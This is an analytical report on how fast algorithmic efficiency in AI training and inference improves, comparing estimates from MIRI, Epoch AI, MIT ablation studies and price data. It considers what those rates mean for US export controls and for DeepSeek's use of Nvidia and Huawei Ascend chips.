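A critic in the comments blamed the high result on two models that had used a lot of compute for their ability, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. MIRI reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median. The critic accepted that the charge was wrong but not that the method was sound. MIRI's researcher and the critic then forecast how much less compute would be needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later. The researcher expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold, both with wide ranges. The critic also thought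 that a forecast of test scores would overstate real catch-up.

MIRI also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is consistent with a fast rate of efficiency gains. But the newer model was more expensive to run because it generated far more text to reach each answer.

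### The falling price of a given score

Export controls also limit how many people a developer can serve, so the compute needed to run a model matters too. Developers seldom disclose it, but they publish prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) recovered price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive. They multiplied each model's price per token (a word or fragment of a word) by the number of tokens it used to complete a test. Earlier work had found that the price per token fell by up to 1,000-fold a year, but that figure exaggerates the saving because reasoning models use many more tokens.

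Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 5.3-fold a year (90 per cent interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for software repair used only 13 observations, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 includes the possibility that prices rose.

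Better methods explain only part of this, since hardware also gets cheaper and sellers compete. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, reasoning that competition leaves little profit in their prices. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was roughly threefold a year, with intervals that together run from 1.4 to 7.9.

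That threefold figure applies only to the best-value models. When all open-weight models are included, the adjusted figure is 0.85 on the science questions, which would mean no progress, and 1.9 on mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues defend the narrower sample by arguing that cost-conscious buyers would choose from it and that developers build other models for speed or for skills these tests miss. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold figure estimates the improvement available to cost-conscious users rather than the improvement in the typical model.

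By contrast, running the models that set record scores on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. A developer with a fixed stock of inference chips can therefore serve more people at last year's level of quality, but it may struggle to offer the best current model to as many users as before.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer figures have not narrowed the range much. In February, Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Ho, who wrote the piece, also reported a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of threefold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses two- to sixfold, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes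 3 to 60.

In October, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to get an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He wanted the rate at which a fixed amount of compute can do more of the same work, so he relied mainly on the threefold result from *The Price of Progress*; the other three estimates concern training. His figure is therefore mostly a careful average of older evidence. His conclusions depend on it more than on any other input, and he notes that the existing estimates disagree by an order of magnitude.

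Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest figure, progress of around 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed. The figure therefore excludes gains from cleaner data and better choices of model size, two of the main ways developers save compute.

Several sources put the efficiency gain at around threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time, the threefold result from *The Price of Progress* and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The first two figures don't independently confirm each other and could easily have differed, because the halving time describes the compute used to train models up to 2023, while the threefold result describes the compute used to run models in 2024 and 2025.

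The table converts each rate *a* into the time needed to cut a requirement tenfold, which is 1/log₁₀ *a* years. For training compute, this time is also the delay that the formula in the previous section gives for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips. Ranges in the last column run from the slowest rate to the fastest.

| Estimate | What falls | Yearly factor (range) | Years to fall tenfold (range) |
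|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Compute, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Tadepalli | Compute for a fixed task, four estimates pooled | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 2.5 (5.5–1.1) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute | 2.8 (1.5–64) | 2.2 (6.1–0.6) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute | 3 (2–40) | 2.1 (3.3–0.6) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | Inference compute, inferred from prices | 3 (1.4–7.9) | 2.1 (7.5–1.1) |
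| Gundlach and colleagues, unadjusted | Price of a given score | 5–10 | 1.4–1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, equation | Training compute | 6 (1–50) | 1.3 (never–0.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct lines | Training compute | 10 (2–400) | 1.0 (3.3–0.4) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Training compute, including post-training | 10 (2–50) | 1.0 (3.3–0.6) |
| MIRI, median line | Training compute | 16 | 0.8 |
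| MIRI, researcher's overall view | Training compute | 20 (2–200) | 0.8 (3.3–0.4) |
| MIRI, weighted average | Training compute | 60 | 0.6 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI set out to measure catch-up progress, which requires only release dates, scores and compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how good a model developers in 2023 could have built with the compute of 2025. Researchers have to estimate that from families of models that share a recipe, as Ho and colleagues did with Llama. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers know the goal is reachable and may be able to learn from the model that reached it first.

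The measured gain also depends on the test and the target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why with an example from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown had rebuilt 15 models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. Older models could also have reached such an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter less. An older model might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a very hard target, so better methods seem to account for nearly all of the gain. *The Price of Progress* shows the same pattern. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

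Developers also train for the tests. They choose data that resemble well-known questions, and some questions leak into the training text by accident. Newer models have had more chance to benefit from both. The index that MIRI used leans towards recent tests, including some that require a model to use software tools, a skill hardly anyone trained for in 2023. This raises newer models' scores relative to older ones, which increases the measured rate of efficiency gains. Epoch AI would discount the estimates only slightly for this, because models do apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

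Distillation can appear to save an enormous amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability for about 3 per cent of the compute. But these estimates normally count only the compute used to train the student, not the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, while MIRI included them, arguing that followers can learn from existing models. That choice may explain less of the gap than one would expect, because putting the distilled models back changed the sixfold estimate only to fivefold. However, developers often do not say how they trained a model, so the original sample probably already included some distilled models.

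Post-training is the largest gap in these measurements. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training compute, according to Epoch AI, but few developers report how much compute they spend on post-training. MIRI left it out, assuming that it used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in its sample. Reasoning models also shift some of the computation from training to inference, and because these studies count only training compute, they treat that shift as a pure efficiency gain.

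Compute figures are often missing or wrong. Many of the best models are closed, and outsiders have no reliable estimate of their compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, would probably have been the first model at Grok 3's level, perhaps with less compute, but MIRI had no good figure for it. MIRI's analysis therefore started from Grok 3, which made the later fall in compute look steeper. An early version of the analysis produced a rate of about 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models. The method selects whichever model seems to have used the least compute, so it tends to select models whose listed compute is too low.

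Estimates of yearly efficiency gains are even less reliable when the models being compared were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. The difference in compute is probably because xAI used far more than it needed for Grok 4.

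### The rate for a follower and the rate for a leader

Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a developer trying to reach a level others have already reached, because it includes the gains from distillation, published methods and knowing that the level is achievable. A reasonable working figure is that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls tenfold a year, so a developer with a tenfold shortage would be delayed by about a year. The true rate could easily be half or twice that. It is probably lower for practical work than for test scores, and lower still for a developer without access to the outputs of the best models.

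The catch-up rate is a poor guide for a developer that wants to lead, because leading depends on progress at the frontier. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that better methods alone would raise frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier actually rose by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A frontier developer that stopped adding compute would therefore have advanced at little more than half the observed pace, assuming it could still have made the same discoveries without more compute for experiments.

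On the same scale, with *k* at 0.168, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be 0.39 units behind, or about eight months at the frontier's pace. Using each Llama family's own value of *k* gives lags of six to ten months.

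## Experiments on which improvements work at small scale

Published records show that models need less compute each year to reach a given score, but not which changes in method reduced it. Researchers can find out with an ablation, in which they train the same model with and without one improvement and compare the compute each version needs to reach the same loss. If the version without the improvement needs 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the version with it needs 2 × 10¹⁵, the gain is 1.5-fold. For a developer short of chips, it matters whether the gain is as large in a small model as in a big one, and how much compute it took to find the improvement.

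### Modest gains in small models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from a team at MIT, measures how much individual past improvements contributed to efficiency. The team started with a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They then replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. The largest efficiency gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, from after each layer to before it. A modern optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold.

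Multiplying such figures together overstates progress. For four of the changes, the product was 3.55. But when the team reversed all four at once, the resulting old-style transformer needed only 1.33 times the compute. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because the parts don't suit each other.

The complete modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from published records. In the first version of the paper, the team allowed for up to another tenfold gain from changes they hadn't tested, but the total was still under 100-fold. Either the records were badly misleading or the gains are larger in larger models.

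### Two gains that grow with compute

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once. The MIT team trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each budget *C*. The loss above an unavoidable floor of 1.9 was:

transformer: 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

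LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two expressions equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39, to match a transformer trained with *C*. When the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold, so the efficiency gain from switching to a transformer rises about 2.4-fold.

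| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs for equal loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

The other change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text. The usual Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. By the MIT team's formula, this rebalancing saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the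 compute needed by a factor of 3.4 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³.

For a 2023 budget, roughly 10²² FLOP on the team's trend, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla rebalancing 3.7, and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first two changes, both of which depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total. A 6.5-fold gap remains between this total and 22,000, and better data could explain some of it.

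These totals are sensitive to revisions and assumptions. The 2025 version of the paper gave 6,930-fold, and a revision in November 2026 halved that. If the gap between the two exponents is a quarter smaller than the team measured, the total falls to 485-fold, and if it is a quarter larger, the total rises to 35,860-fold, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The choice of compute budget matters as much. GPT-4 used about 2,000 times more compute than the team's 2023 figure, and at that budget the same curves would give around 60,000-fold.

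Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates from tiny training runs across about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The study's team concedes that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers. Earlier experiments disagree with each other: Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers scale better than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference in 2022 between transformers and hybrids of the two designs. The gain probably does grow with compute, because it already grew within the range the team tested, but any figure for its size at the frontier is close to a guess.

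If the team is right about the direction, the yearly rates in the previous section partly reflect growing compute budgets. Suppose each transformer in a series is trained with more compute than the last, but the algorithm stays the same. Their measured efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but would not rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

### Sorting improvements by scale

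Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the model is large. They class the transformer and mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only a few of a model's many sub-networks for each token, as compute-dependent. From published results, they estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts. Their estimates for compute-independent changes are under twofold.

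The researchers then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, to test five changes. Two were compute-dependent changes to attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens. Multi-query attention shares some of the stored values to save memory, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The three compute-independent changes were layer normalisation, rotary position encoding (the word-order method that the MIT team also tested) and FlashAttention, which reorganises the calculation so that the chip moves less data. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

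| Change | Group | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| All three independent changes | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

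The compute-dependent changes improved with model size, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. Two model sizes can't show whether they would go on to become useful, and the experiments left out the biggest changes in the group, mixture-of-experts and the switch to transformers. The combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. On this evidence they depend on scale too, in the opposite direction, which doesn't fit their classification well. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped each run at 50,000 steps, when a full-size run takes about 600,000, so some of the gain may come from faster early learning that would matter less by the end.

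FLOP counts miss most of the benefit of FlashAttention. It saved almost no arithmetic but cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes on the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes on the larger. A developer short of chips is limited by chip-hours, so saving them this way is as useful as saving them by reducing arithmetic.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gain from mixture-of-experts depends on scale. The MIT team, relying on earlier studies, treats the gain as at most twofold and the same at every scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, found that the advantage grows with compute. A 17.5-billion-parameter model built to test the study's formula was over seven times as efficient as a conventional equivalent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 reply to the MIT paper, cites another group's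 estimate of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and argues that the MIT paper understates how much progress depends on scale. In its November revision, the MIT team accepted that newer mixture-of-experts recipes might be scale-dependent but excluded them because they came after the period it studied.

### What it cost to invent the methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute went into developing 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on. Barnett, who works at MIRI, went back to the original paper for each innovation and added up the compute used in its experiments.

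Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth the speed of a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But some need many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads the working data of a training run across chips, needed hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s.

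Barnett then estimated that about half the innovations would have been possible under a hypothetical cap at GPT-2's training compute, on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. The two sets are not identical, since ZeRO falls within the compute cap but exceeds the hardware cap. Both caps are very tight. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform 10²¹ FLOP in about four days, and the November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence only above roughly 760 H100s. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

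The catalogue cannot fully support that conclusion. It covers published successes, so it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work that shows whether a method still helps in a large model. Denain and Wu's finding that experiments and other research take up most of a developer's research compute suggests it leaves out a lot of work. It also omits methods that closed labs kept secret and everything after pre-training. The catalogue counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer, so losing half of the innovations could mean losing far more or far less than half of the gains.

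Developing an innovation also takes more compute over time. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, slightly more than the licensing threshold. But researchers under a cap would presumably use less compute. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner, which his count doesn't reflect.

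### Cheap to discover, expensive to exploit

Barnett finds that researchers can invent methods with few chips, while the MIT paper finds that most of the measured gain depends on using ever more compute. Both can be true because discovering a method can take far less compute than getting its full benefit. Discovering the transformer took a few per cent of GPT-2's training compute. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer already matched its rivals in the original translation tests with 20 to 50 times less compute, so its advantage was visible without a giant cluster. But to get a gain of thousands of times, a developer needed hundreds of times more compute than the discovery took.

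Some methods are hard to discover at small scale. Chinchilla rebalancing makes almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a lab limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to look for it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the imbalance Chinchilla corrected lasted until 2022 partly because it did so little harm in smaller models and partly because finding it took many massive runs. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. A lab that cannot run large tests therefore does not know which of its discoveries to keep.

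Forethought argues that abundant compute also makes improvements easier to discover. If a method is a thousand times better at large scale, even a bad implementation might be a hundred times better, and researchers could hardly miss it. At small scale, they would need more skill or luck to spot the same method.

For a country under export controls, the resources needed to discover better methods may matter less than either study implies, because its developers can read about many of the best ones. But they still need enough compute to get the full benefit. The identity *E* = *C* × *A* treats efficiency as a single number, but if a gain grows with compute, *A* depends on *C*. On the MIT curves, the gain from switching to transformers is 2.4 times smaller for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute than for the leader. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each developer's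 model, the gap between them is therefore 24-fold instead of tenfold.

Because efficiency gains are smaller at small scale, a developer with limited compute also waits longer to reach a given capability. Forethought uses the first version of the MIT paper to compare efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025. The gain was 21,400-fold at the growing compute budgets of leading models but 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, so efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. With a 13-month doubling time, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would need about 3.6 years to match the leader's current model, compared with 2.2 years under the standard eight-month estimate. Better methods alone may take even longer, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from adopting the transformer, which can't be repeated.

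### Better data

None of these experiments tested training data, which may be where a developer with few chips can gain the most. A September 2026 study on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, comes closest to replicating the earlier work. It combined seven model recipes with seven collections of text, each representing a year from 2019 to 2025, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. It measured scores on ten fairly easy tests instead of loss, because loss isn't comparable when the text differs.

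Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and newer model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The study's joint rate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two figures would give. The modest gain from model recipes fits the MIT ablations, but both studies used small runs, which cannot show gains that appear only at large scale.

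The gains from better data may not carry over to large models either. Removing bad text helps a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model can learn from almost any text, and it performs worse if heavy filtering leaves so little data that it must train on the same material dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Filtering would then be most valuable to developers with the least compute, unlike the transformer, which helps more as compute grows.

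OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, after three hours of training on eight H100s. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the author, who says he is no expert, guesses that the 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better data (8-fold), better learning methods (5-fold) and engineering (2.5-fold). If he is right, a developer with a fixed set of chips would have gained about 100-fold from the last three.

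### Reinforcement learning and today's frontier

Many recent advances came from reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever earned a reward, so a model that never solves a problem has no success to learn from. According to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the method began to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to earn some reward by themselves. Epoch AI similarly argues that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then.

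Reinforcement learning appears to be scale-dependent too, but nobody has measured by how much. Forethought points to studies in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and calls the evidence suggestive. An experiment like the MIT team's would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes last, after many choices about data and earlier training that also affect the result. This dependence on scale may not stop a developer who is short of chips, because they can start from a capable model that someone else has released and avoid most of the computation needed for pre-training.

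The largest runs in the MIT and 2026 experiments used between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, while Forethought puts today's leading training runs at around 10²⁶, at least ten million times more. Some evidence from frontier models also doesn't fit well with the idea that efficiency gains depend on scale. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. If so, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could match more of the recent progress than the transformer's history suggests, provided it can get data of the same quality.

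## What Chinese developers have trained and run, and on which chips

In January 2025, DeepSeek became the standard example of using efficiency to get around export controls. It had released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and it released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January. A week later, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed and that strong AI does not need huge numbers of advanced American chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds some merit in the first conclusion but rejects the second.

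### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute and bandwidth

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the methods in unusual detail. The largest saving comes from mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In most layers, a small router scores 256 sub-networks, called experts, and passes the token to the eight with the highest scores. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text required roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much, but it would probably also have been better, so the true saving is smaller. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind and the others sit idle. DeepSeek's software therefore lowers an expert's score slightly when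 it has too many tokens and raises it when it has too few.

V3 also needs less memory for attention. While a model writes, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a long conversation, the cache can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 stores one short compressed vector per token instead and reconstructs the full set when needed. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3 per cent, so each chip can serve more users or longer documents.

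Most of V3's arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers, whereas developers usually train with 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed of each multiplication and halves the memory needed to store the numbers. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can reduce the precision of all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also moved running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 additions and kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

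The last big saving was in network time. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between servers, which took about as long as the calculations. Doing the two in turn would have left the chips waiting about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that exchanges data for one batch of text while the chips work on another. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of the processing units on each chip to move data, and limited each token to at most four servers.

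Only mixture of experts greatly reduces the number of operations. The other methods get more work out of each chip-hour or let each chip serve more users.

### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs. Heim and Huang, in an essay published by ChinaTalk in late January 2025, add staff, data and infrastructure to the missing costs. The figure also includes only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, although V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, which needed its own training.

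The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated, from anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. On that estimate, V3's cluster was about 4 per cent of their Hopper chips. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis broke the total down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia made for China. Heim and Huang mention a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s, which doesn't match that breakdown. On either account, DeepSeek had far more chips than V3's final training run used, and Heim and Huang think it needed them to find its efficient methods by trial and error.

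The H800 was a product of badly designed controls. The October 2022 rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, kept the processing power the same, and sold the chip legally in China until October 2023. American officials had understood the mistake by December 2022, according to former officials who spoke to CSIS. V3 therefore shows that good engineers can work around slow connections between chips. It is much weaker evidence that they can work without advanced chips, because for DeepSeek's purposes an H800 performed much like an H100.

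DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as quoted by Heim and Huang, said that the company needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and that a further twofold gap in data efficiency meant "this requires 4x the computing power". He added, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Heim and Huang give no date for these remarks but had quoted them by late January 2025. They present the fourfold figure as a disadvantage in compute, but Liang was describing how much more compute a Chinese developer would need for the same result. In the identity *E* = *C* × *A*, that is a shortfall in *A*, on top of any shortage of chips.

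### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained them on 33 and 32 trillion tokens respectively, more than twice as many as V3. At six operations per active parameter per token, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and V4-Flash about 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter less than V3. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, finds that the pre-trained V4-Flash model beats the pre-trained model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. This is a gain in efficiency, but it can't be expressed as a yearly rate because V4-Flash scored higher as well as using less compute.

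Most of the new methods reduce the arithmetic and memory needed for long inputs. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the length of a document quadruples the arithmetic for attention. Most of V4's layers use one of two shortcuts. Some merge the stored numbers for every four tokens into one entry and use only the most relevant entries (1,024 of them in V4-Pro). Others merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic for each new token and 10 per cent of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10 per cent and 7 per cent. For short prompts the savings are much smaller, and V4-Pro may need more arithmetic than V3.2 because it uses more parameters per token.

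DeepSeek has disclosed less about the chips used for V4 than for V3. The V3 report's introduction gave the number of chips and hours, but the V4 report gives neither in its introduction or its description of the training setup. It does describe a test of a new way of overlapping calculation and communication, on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. In ordinary inference, the new method ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good conventional version. The code DeepSeek published is for Nvidia's chips.

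By the same report's rule of thumb for chip designers, each gigabyte per second of network bandwidth is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second with V4-Pro. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives Huawei's ratings for its newest chip as 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and up to 2,000 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth, about 12 times what the rule requires. Based on these ratings, network bandwidth shouldn't prevent DeepSeek from using Ascend chips.

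### Running, adjusting and training models on Ascend

A chipmaker may announce support for a model on the day the model is released. Such support means that someone has adapted the software so that the model runs on the company's chips. It does not show how fast or cheaply the model runs, or which chips the developer used to train it.

Inference at scale is a bigger achievement, and Chinese companies already do it. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, reported in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (October 2025) that operators in China had begun to serve strong models on Huawei and Cambricon chips. Each request needs only a modest group of chips, and a failure spoils a few answers at most. Serving users on Huawei's Ascend chips also frees Nvidia chips for training, which can help a developer train better models even if it never trains on Ascend.

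In pre-training, thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks, and a small numerical error on one chip can spread through the whole model. DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* also refers to reports that the company had struggled with the performance of Huawei's hardware.

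Software is part of the problem. Developers program Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Every operation in a model needs a small program, or kernel, tuned to the chip, and programmers have been writing and correcting kernels for CUDA for far longer. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature and expects Ascend chips to fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do, but it doesn't estimate the difference. DeepSeek now writes most of its kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language it adopted to save its programmers time. TileLang might also make it easier to move between chips.

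Other Chinese developers seem to be in no hurry to switch to domestic chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* examined vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, and concluded that these companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. In November 2026, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* similarly reported that large technology companies other than DeepSeek still depend heavily on CUDA for training.

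DeepSeek's plans have moved towards Huawei. According to Hardwareluxx, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference and, at first, not for training new large models. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed this. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a 3 November report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the core hardware for that run. The September and November reports may concern different clusters, or DeepSeek may have changed its mind. V5 is still a plan, and the trouble with R2 is a reason to wait for the result.

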